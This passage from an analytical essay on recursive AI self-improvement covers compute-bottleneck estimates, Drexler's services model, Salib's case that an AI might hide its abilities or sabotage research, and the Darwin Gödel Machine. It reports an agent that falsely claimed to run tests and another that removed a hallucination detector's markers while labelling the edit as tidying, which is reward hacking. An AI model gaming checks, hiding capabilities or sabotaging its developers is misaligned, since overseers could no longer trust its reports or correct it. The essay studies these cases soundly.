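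In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out that if σ is above 1, the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if software research got easier as the field advanced, and so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

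Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. Their estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, and those models kept growing, so the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

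The same spending records support both answers, depending on what the companies are assumed to be buying. Wages were a falling share of their spending. If they were buying raw compute, its price was falling, so they were replacing expensive labour with a cheaper alternative. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, the price of each experiment was rising faster than wages, and they kept paying for them, presumably because their researchers couldn't do without them.

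The data are too limited to choose between these readings. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most of those years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they concede that the assumption could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong. The higher estimate is fragile too, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

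Eth and Davidson had already offered several replies to the objection. Better software lets a fixed set of chips run more experiments, because each one needs less compute. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run begins, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. Small experiments can also replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

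Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps only if useful experiments stay the same size. If they have to grow with the best model, as in Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, a gain in efficiency makes both the experiments and the best model more powerful, and the laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Working from small models doesn't remove this limit either, unless AI keeps getting better at using them. A constant thousandfold advantage raises the limit on research effort once but doesn't keep raising it. The disagreement is therefore about whether discoveries made on small models still work in large ones.

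Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at the intermediate case, where σ is 1 and each extra researcher helps, but less than the one before. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds. Doubling the researchers then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, which cuts the effective r to a third of its original value and puts it below 1. So the loop speeds up only if the original r is above 3.

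### Estimates from 2026

The returns parameter, r, treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits r in two. Efficiency returns measure how fast AI gets cheaper at research tasks it can already do. Capability returns measure how fast the tasks only humans can do stop holding research back. Both must be above 1 for the loop to sustain an acceleration, because AI labour can't do the tasks that still need people, however cheap it gets, and even if AI could do every task, there would have to be enough copies to do the work.

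Capability returns came out at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency figure is barely above 1, the level needed for progress to speed up. In the formula above, with a first doubling of six months, it makes each doubling about 4 per cent shorter than the last, and the whole series takes more than eleven years. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability that the acceleration will happen.

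Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains affects this result more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an acceleration, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model, so the result doesn't resolve the objection about chips. Earlier work shows how much that omission could matter. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models was 1.89 before they allowed for compute, and a third of that is 0.63.

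In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop already sustains itself with people still involved. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their rough figures, the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent, using a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers that they consider very likely too high. That gain is too small, but they think the gain per point is increasing. The group includes Whitfill and Wu, and it describes the pair's 2025 findings on compute as inconclusive.

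Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that any acceleration would be smooth. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and some of those have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. They expect spurts of progress that stall when the unimproved parts become the bottleneck.

### What would settle the disagreement

Participants at the Georgetown workshop in July 2025 disagreed about the same bottlenecks. Toner and colleagues describe four scenarios that participants envisioned. In the first, an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of the research and raises productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, and soon overcomes each remaining obstacle. In the second, automation also spreads, but progress fizzles because the research yields too little to keep the process going. In the third, some tasks resist automation and limit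 the overall speed of research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. In the fourth, an expanding pie, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will show in advance which of these views is right, because each side can explain away the other's best examples. For instance, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress attributed it to poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. A rising share of automated tasks might also mean either that full automation is near, or that AI has finished the easy tasks and progress is about to stall.

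Some observations would still help. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a laboratory's direction. The time AI takes to reach each level gives some indication of when it will reach the highest. If people keep finding new work that AI can't do, that supports the expanding pie view. A laboratory that spends more of its compute on experiments designed by AI presumably trusts the AI's judgement.

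Controlled experiments could test the compute objection more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, possibly with AI systems doing the work. They also propose a much cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely speed up progress, the objection is probably right.

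### What the speed means for the order

The returns parameter, r, describes what happens after AI takes over the research. It doesn't measure whether strong agent risk has already appeared by then, so a high or low r is no evidence for or against Drexler's order. If that order holds, r helps determine how long the safe period lasts.

Over the first few doublings, the starting pace matters more than r. Suppose that strong agent risk appears three doublings after the loop begins, and that a company tests its newest system thoroughly every three months. If the first doubling takes six months, all three take 25 months at r = 0.7 and 13 months at r = 2, so the company can test at least four times in either case. If the first doubling takes one month, all three take 4.2 months at r = 0.7, which leaves time for at least one test. At r = 2 they take 2.2 months, so the loop could begin just after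 one test and produce a dangerous agent before the next.

AI might not become more dangerous as quickly as its software becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and other work that is easy to check, while its broader abilities lag behind. Participants at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how long such a lag would last. Some thought it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the outside world, before it could run a company or manipulate people. A long lag would favour Drexler's order. But his distilled learner is meant to pick up new subjects easily, so its lag would depend mostly on what people chose to teach it.

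Developers could also lengthen the safe period by slowing down. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit in advance not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent one, unless they have strong safeguards. With a recent doubling time of six months, three doublings at that maximum pace would take 3.6 months, just long enough to guarantee that at least one quarterly test takes place during them.

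Without such a limit, a company might cross both thresholds between two tests. It could still have a checkpoint from every generation, but it would not have tested any of the systems built between those tests. It would have to work out which checkpoint was safe to restart from while the dangerous agent was already running.

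## Drexler's 2019 services model: improvement without a single self-improving agent

Eth and Davidson's calculation does not depend on whether the automated researchers are one system with aims of its own or thousands of limited programs. The difference matters a great deal for Drexler's 2015 assumption that the ability to improve AI would come before dangerous agents. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives an argument for that assumption. Drexler holds that AI research consists of many separate tasks, and that a program with a limited job can take over each of them. AI technology as a whole could then improve recursively, with no obvious limit on its speed, even if no system had goals of its own.

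### AI research as a collection of services

Drexler calls these limited jobs services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client with limited time and resources. His usual example is translation. To translate superbly, a system might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but its task ends once it returns the translated text. In a talk in London in 2018, Drexler said that such a system could operate at a superintelligent level and still not be an agent.

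AI research also breaks down into tasks, such as designing networks, inventing training methods, writing tests and laying out chips. None of them requires a system that is good at everything. Drexler's case that AI will take over all of them is a short deduction:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
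3. So advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

Anyone who thinks some human tasks can never be automated can reject the first premise, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that AI research can be automated.

The loop also starts long before automation is complete. By 2017, researchers had used automated search to find better network designs, rules for adjusting weights and training settings. People still had to decide what the search should cover, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in his newsletter, gives an older example. To train a network, the software has to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for every new family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Programs such as Theano automated this work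 and, together with large datasets and graphics chips, set off the boom in deep learning. Theano wasn't intelligent, but it helped researchers work faster, and they went on to build better tools.

Drexler's model treats general intelligence as another service, that of developing new services. When a customer wants something that no existing system can do, one program interprets the request and asks for clarification, others design, build and test a product, and another monitors it in use. Together, the programs can eventually provide any service that people ask for, although no single program can. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". He said in 2018 that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which most writers picture as a single agent.

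In Drexler's 2015 proposal, one very capable AI system rewrote the others, so the proposal depended heavily on that system being trustworthy. The services model instead spreads the ability to improve AI across many programs, each of which can be too limited to plan anything on its own. Drexler adds that competition to make these programs efficient will keep them focused on their tasks, because computation spent on anything else, such as planning world domination, is waste.

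### How people could direct the research without slowing it

If human control made research much slower, companies that gave up that control would pull ahead. Drexler thinks people can avoid most of this slowdown by treating basic research and applications differently. Basic research produces components, such as better training algorithms, that don't act on the world directly, so he thinks it needs little human intervention. Applications do affect people, but finding out what people want is already part of building a good application. For example, a company designing a scheduling system for a hospital needs to consult the hospital anyway to make the system useful.

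Drexler also distinguishes taking part in the research from guiding and monitoring it. Suppose an automated system tries a thousand variations of a training method every day. If a person had to approve each one, the research could go only as fast as that person. But if people chose the objective and computing budget and reviewed the results once a week while the system kept working, the research would barely slow down.

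AI could help with the guidance. Developers could train a model on news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events to predict whether people would approve of a proposed action. A planning system could check its proposals against this model's predictions before recommending anything. Drexler expects leaders to make the largest decisions themselves. His example is a military planning system that offers commanders several strategies that balance effect on the enemy, harm to civilians and international opinion differently. Commanders would have time to choose because strategy unfolds slowly, even though tactics may have to run at machine speed.

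People can do some monitoring even if every component is opaque, because they can see which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it requested a service to help synthesise a nerve poison, that would be a reason to stop it.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that basic research needs little supervision. A training algorithm can't do anything by itself, but its faults can reappear in every model that developers train with it. If a new algorithm produces slightly higher scores by making models more inclined to cheat, the harm will show up only later, in the applications. By then, the automated research systems may have built several more generations on it. A weekly review would prevent this only if reviewers could recognise the fault from the results they saw.

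### Why self-modifying agents would arrive late

Drexler argues that automated AI research will come before powerful self-modifying agents. Building such an agent is itself AI development, so a technology that can do it can also take over ordinary development tasks, and developers will have plenty of those waiting. By the time AI is good enough to build the agent, they will already have experience using slightly weaker versions of the technology for those tasks.

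Putting all the research abilities into a single agent would then take extra work, because developers would have to integrate those abilities tightly and make the system run by itself. Drexler sees no practical benefit that would justify the effort, since the services can already do whatever the agent could do for a customer. He concludes that self-modifying agents would appear, if at all, in a world that already has superhuman services. Some of those services could help people design safer agents, and others could provide security against dangerous ones.

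This argument supports the weak form of Drexler's 2015 assumption better than the strong form. It gives a reason to think that the ability to improve AI could come before dangerous agents. Whether developers are already on a path where it does depends on what they choose to build, and therefore on their incentives. Drexler makes that choice the central issue in a later essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, where he writes that once AI automates AI development, the question changes from what people can build to what they should build first.

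Drexler also does not think the safe period would last by itself. Many people want to create AGI, and superhuman services would make it easier, so he expects somebody to do it unless others prevent it. In his ordering, people therefore get a head start of unknown length, which they would have to use to prepare defences.

The services model also lets developers return a single component to an earlier checkpoint. If the program that writes tests for new models begins to write bad tests, they can load an earlier version of that program and leave everything else in place. This takes much less work than redeveloping a whole system, and they can do it as soon as they suspect a problem. But it works only if the components are separate enough that the others don't have the same fault.

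### Whether the services can stay separate

The model works only if AI research can be divided into tasks that separate systems can perform, those systems can compete successfully with general agents, and developers have no strong reason to build such agents anyway.

Much of AI research divides well into separate tasks. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two systems that improved parts of AI systems, both worked on problems where a program could score each attempt. Setting a laboratory's direction is harder to separate from other tasks because it depends on the results of all of them. Drexler answers that coordination is itself a task that another service can perform. This is true, but a service that coordinates a laboratory's work for two years has to make long-term plans, allocate resources and adjust to setbacks. That looks a lot like the kind of agent his model was supposed to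 make unnecessary. He admits that no sharp line separates services from agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Drexler didn't foresee a change in how developers train AI, and it complicates the condition about competition. In 2018 he doubted that anyone could sensibly train one system to do everything, since no single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and playing tennis. He similarly argued in his report that a car that both drives well and makes witty conversation would do better with separate resources for each. Within a few years, developers had found that a single objective, predicting text, improved many skills at once. They now usually train one large general model and adapt it to particular jobs.

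The reason is partly cost. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a specialist model from scratch, and $500 million to train a general model plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. For ten tasks, the specialists cost $100 million and the general model costs $510 million. For a hundred tasks, the specialists cost $1 billion and the general model costs $600 million. The general model is cheaper once there are at least 56 tasks, and a company that wants to automate most office work has many more than that.

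The way people use general models fits the services model better than the way people make them. One copy of a model can translate a letter while another fixes a bug, and both can stop when they finish. Drexler had always allowed a service to have broad knowledge, as long as its task was limited. In June 2025, he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that workflows the industry calls "agentic" organise behaviour around particular tasks.

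However, the change weakens several of his safeguards. Developers can't rely on a component lacking knowledge if every component starts from a model trained on much of the internet. Drexler also wanted independent systems to check one another's work, as rival engineering teams do. If the system that writes the code and the system that reviews it are copies of one general model, they may miss the same faults or share the same unwanted aim. Going back to an earlier version of one component won't remove a problem that came from the general model. The developers would have to replace the general model and then everything they built from it.

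### The case for agents over tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice. An agent would be faster because it wouldn't have to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. It could also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use its computation. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions when he commented on the services model in 2019.

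Drexler doesn't object to agents in themselves. He counts a self-driving car as a service because its task is limited, even though it plans and acts without waiting for approval. So the advantage in speed doesn't require an agent with broad goals. The advantage in learning doesn't either, because a system can choose the next chemistry experiment and then stop.

He also points out that a single agent learns slowly. If a thousand cars send their experience to a central developer, the developer gathers it a thousand times as fast as one car could, and the training cost per car falls to a thousandth of what it would be for a single car. The developer can also test the new software before any car uses it. A car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete. This favours central development over agents that each improve themselves, but it doesn't show that the developer will give the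 agents limited tasks.

Branwen's argument is stronger for tasks with no natural end, such as increasing the value of an investment fund. The owners could divide this into services by having an AI system propose several strategies each quarter and choosing one themselves, but letting the system decide would save them time and attention. Drexler replies that decision-makers won't want to give up their power, and that speed matters less in strategy. This is convincing when the decision-maker is a general or the head of a large company, but somebody who owns five hundred small automated businesses might prefer not to read the quarterly proposals.

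Drexler names systems that maximise money as a particularly hard case, and he thinks people may well build them. In 2018 he described a "nasty" possibility in which somebody gives such a system open access to the internet and lets it keep learning without any checks. His third condition is therefore the least secure. Leading AI companies evidently see some value in general-purpose agents, since they already use them in their own research, but an agent that works on an assigned task is still providing a service in Drexler's sense. His model fails when somebody finds it profitable to give an agent an open-ended task.

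*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* addresses the fear that today's many AI systems will almost inevitably merge into one opaque, wilful agent. Drexler writes that people are working hard to prevent this and that their effort is "probably adequate". His 2019 report relied more on the weakness of the incentives to create such an agent. If the outcome depends on effort, people have to keep working to ensure that the ability to build more capable successors comes before dangerous agents.

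### Whether AI could become dangerous before it improves itself much

People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, once expected self-improvement to play a larger part. Soares and Bensinger explained in 2022, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, how this view had changed. In the early 2000s, no approach to AI worked very well. It seemed reasonable to suppose that researchers would first have to understand intelligence and could then write a small, clean program able to take over the work of improving itself. Their colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this route likely. Instead, deep learning produced capable systems by methods closer to brute force, and people gained little understanding of how those systems worked.

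The first generally intelligent AI might therefore be too complicated and messy to understand itself. Soares and Bensinger suggest that it could master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood its own mind. They say the big change in their thinking over the previous decade was realizing that people "might be able to fumble their way to AGI" that is extremely dangerous before it does much self-improvement. They still consider it plausible that the first such systems could examine their own design and become much more capable, in which case self-improvement would matter early.

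This directly challenges Drexler's order, but it compares nanotechnology with the hardest kind of self-improvement. An AI doesn't have to understand its own weights to build a better AI. People understand very little about the weights of language models, yet they have repeatedly built better ones by improving the data, training methods and chips. An AI system could do the same kind of work. Machine learning research is probably also easier to learn than nanotechnology, because its experiments run on computers and give results within hours or weeks, while a new molecular machine has to work in a laboratory.

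Soares and Bensinger's argument is more persuasive as a point about who builds the dangerous system. If human engineers can build one by making general models larger and training them for longer, self-improvement doesn't have to come first. The same training also improves many skills together, so an AI may reach expert level in software engineering, persuasion and planning at about the same time. Whichever skill came first, developers might have too little time before the others followed to build and test the limited services that Drexler wants.

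The services model's answer is a recommendation that developers train general models less broadly, or stop before the models become dangerous, and use the ones they have to automate research. Nothing in deep learning prevents this, but companies would have to hold back from building the general systems that currently cost them least per task.

### An AI that would rather not build its successor

Salib argues that an AI system with goals of its own might decline to build a successor it couldn't control. If so, a dangerous agent could come first and then stop the loop of AI systems building more capable successors.

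Salib explains why an AI could fail to control its successor even though, unlike people, it could train the successor with exactly the same reward that it had itself. Suppose that the system in his paper clip parable, which came to value bending metal, trains a more capable system with the same reward. The new system discovers that casting metal in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the reward, but the first system wanted metal to be bent and now has a powerful rival for the supply of metal.

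Exact copies of a system would have the same aims, but they could still be rivals. If a system cares about the metal it bends itself, its copy will care about the metal the copy bends. Faster hardware would be a safer improvement because it doesn't change the weights. But the system might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would be more likely to notice.

An AI's behaviour would depend on when it acquires each of the three abilities that Salib ranks: recognising the threat from a more capable system, building such a system, and aligning that system with the AI's own goals. Salib also considers the orders he thinks are less likely.

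| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognise, build, align | Builds no successor until it can align one |
| Recognise, align, build | Builds no successor until it has all three abilities |
| Build, recognise, align | Builds successors at first, then stops until it can align them |
| Build, align, recognise | Builds successors without a pause |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Builds successors as soon as it can |

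Salib expects the first order, and from it he predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it. People could use that time to solve the alignment problem themselves.

Salib's argument about when AI becomes willing to improve AI complicates Drexler's assumption about when it becomes able to. An agent with its own goals might have this ability and hide it. Its developers would then believe they didn't yet have an AI that could improve AI, and they might keep making the agent more capable to get one. Salib also suggests that AI systems might obstruct human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. He presents this as a way AI could slow a dangerous race, but a system that secretly sabotages its developers' work is already well on the way to strong agent risk.

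The argument doesn't apply to a service with no goals to protect. Salib says so in a footnote, calling it "a serious danger" that people might use narrow AI systems with no awareness of their own situation to improve AI. Drexler hopes for systems like these. Both therefore expect the least resistance to building successors from systems with no stake in the outcome, but only Drexler finds that reassuring. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people have the intuitions they do about intelligence because every intelligence they had known came from biological evolution. An AI need not want to survive merely because animals do. Training can still give it aims, as it did in the paper clip example, so developers would have to check for them.

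The restraint Salib describes also fails if people build the successors. He accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels without any self-improving system. In practice, people and AI would probably share the work. A company would decide to train a new model, and its current models would write parts of the code without considering what it is for.

It also fails if the AI can align its successor. Salib argues that if alignment were that easy, people would probably have solved it already. But the AI's version of the problem might be easier. A successor trained on similar data by a similar method could be much more like the AI than like a person, so the AI might be able to build a successor that suited it while people still didn't know how to build one that suited them. The loop would then continue, but toward goals that people hadn't chosen.

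Finally, AI systems that wanted to hold back would have to cooperate. Salib thinks they might do this better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there might be only a few of them at first. He concedes that cooperation could break down as people built more. If a model refused to help, a company could also simply load a checkpoint from before the refusals began and train a more willing model from there.

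## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: AI that improved parts of AI systems

In May 2025, two research groups described systems that did some of the research tasks Drexler had expected AI services to take over. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, reduced the training time of the Gemini models it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In both, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores the result.

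### How AlphaEvolve works

A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluation function, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The software picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
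2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to particular lines of the parent.
4. The software applies the changes and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

In the third step, a fast model suggests many ideas, and a slower, stronger model occasionally suggests better ones. The system runs new programs on small tests first, and only promising ones go on to the full evaluation, which can take about a hundred hours of computing. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

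Novikov and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. It did clearly worse without the database, when the models had to start from the original program every time, and it did worse with only a small language model. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better, which could help build the next Gemini.

### What Google gained

One task was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processor capacity is idle. AlphaEvolve tried out assignment rules in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Suppose a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine this score:

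−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the available machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processor capacity and half of its memory, and about −10 if the job would take nine-tenths of its processor capacity and one-tenth of its memory. The rule therefore steers jobs to machines where they would use both resources evenly, so that neither resource sits unused because the other has run out. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of computing resources across all of Google's data centres. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

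AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the grids into blocks. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The work took days, compared with months for human engineers.

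The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training time. They imply a share of roughly 5 per cent, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1 per cent. AI did help to build its successor in this case, but one round of improvement made training only slightly faster.

The evaluation function also limits AlphaEvolve to problems where a program can score the attempts, so Novikov and colleagues exclude those that need experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve is close to a service in Drexler's sense, because it works on a problem that somebody else has defined and returns a program. Google has since made it generally available to cloud customers, according to Google engineer Tamulevičius.

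### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with tests.

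The agent consists of a language model and the harness around it, and only the harness changes. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first version of the harness had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

Each round starts with a parent agent. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.

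After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added tools for editing individual lines, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

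Zhang and colleagues then ran reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| New agents always branch from the best one so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
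| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest working one | 23% | 14% |

When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain therefore didn't depend on the agents getting better at making changes. The other 11 points are the evidence for recursion. They are supported by the fact that 51 per cent of the agents in the full system could still edit code after being changed, compared with 33 per cent when the first agent made all the changes.

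The improvements transferred unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness evolved on SWE-bench, its SWE-bench score rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent. In the harness evolved on Polyglot, the same model's Polyglot score rose by only about one point. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, with the same budget, automatically evolved harnesses do not consistently beat the simpler method of spending more computation on each answer. Some of the SWE-bench gain may come from that simpler method, since making several attempts is one form of it.

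### The archive as a store of checkpoints

The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents. To choose the next parent, the software gives each agent a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its working children. The software picks parents at random in proportion to their weights, so agents that solve many tasks and have few children are the most likely to be picked.

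Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four children. The second solves 40 per cent and the third solves 20 per cent, and neither has any children. The system has a 65 per cent chance of selecting the second-best agent, a 24 per cent chance of selecting the best and an 11 per cent chance of selecting the worst.

Branching from earlier agents was useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that always branched from the best agent so far would have passed them over. Without the archive, a bad change stayed in the code of every later agent, and the score hardly rose.

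The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small working example of restarting from an older checkpoint and developing along another path. This was easier than redeveloping a large model because the saved copies contain readable code and the tests cost a few hundred dollars per agent. The software chose which agents to restart from by their scores and how many working modified copies they had produced, without checking whether they were harmless. Every agent used the same frozen model, so going back to an earlier version could not remove that model's faults.

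*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of clades, each made up of an agent and all its descendants. The same idea applies to safety, because testing a checkpoint shows only how that checkpoint behaves. Developers may have to train several systems from it to learn what it tends to produce.

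### The agent that removed the detector

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude sometimes falsely reported using tools when it had a very long record to read. In one case it reported six successful software tests without running any. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent later relied on a fake report of this kind as evidence that its code worked.

The researchers ran the system again to see whether it could fix this fault. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, by avoiding such imitations and then using real tools throughout. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

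During the 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried to remove invented tool use from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. Its latest modification had removed the markers that the detector needed to recognise invented tool use. A comment in the new code described this change as using a "structured format", which could pass for ordinary tidying.

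The archive recorded each agent's parent and every line that changed between the two. According to Sakana AI, this record let the researchers quickly discover the cheating. Only two sets of changes separated agent 114 from the original agent, and the researchers could read both sets.

This was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task as intended. It doesn't show that the agent had a goal of its own. If one modification in a hundred disables the detector by accident, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of 150 modifications will do so, and a search that selects for high scores will favour that modification. But chance may not be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the checking code.

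Large models also learn to exploit flawed grading during training. Their developers can't find the cause by reading a list of edited lines, because training changes billions of weights at once.

### Where these systems fall in Drexler's order

Neither system could improve AI rapidly and without a set limit, the ability that Drexler's assumption concerns. People chose the programs to improve and the tests to use. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its rule for selecting parents and didn't modify the language model. Schlak reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (July 2026) that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators, told *Der Spiegel* that there was about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five.

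Neither system posed strong agent risk either. They are equally consistent with Drexler's order and the opposite order, because neither of his thresholds had been crossed. They are better evidence for the services model, since they did useful AI research without any goals beyond their tasks.

Even if Drexler is right about the order, the gaming raises a problem for his expectation that an improver without hostile plans would be much easier to control. Selection by score can defeat a test even when no system is trying to, because it favours candidates whose faults the test happens to miss. Drexler's distillation would face the same problem, because the shortest program that passes every test might exploit a flaw in the tests.

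Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists similar failures from two years of building such systems, including changes that pass tests but fail in real use and agents that find ways around their constraints. The company calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

Better grading can reduce reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the harness of a research agent. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system accepts or rejects each rewrite using results on hidden data. In eight days it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The final agent matched or beat one the company's engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per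 cent for the engineers' agent.

Nearly a third of the results still involved cheating, and the evidence for recursion is weak. The engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites in the main run, and when Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the evolved agents, they couldn't establish that it did better.

### Systems that changed weights and training in 2026

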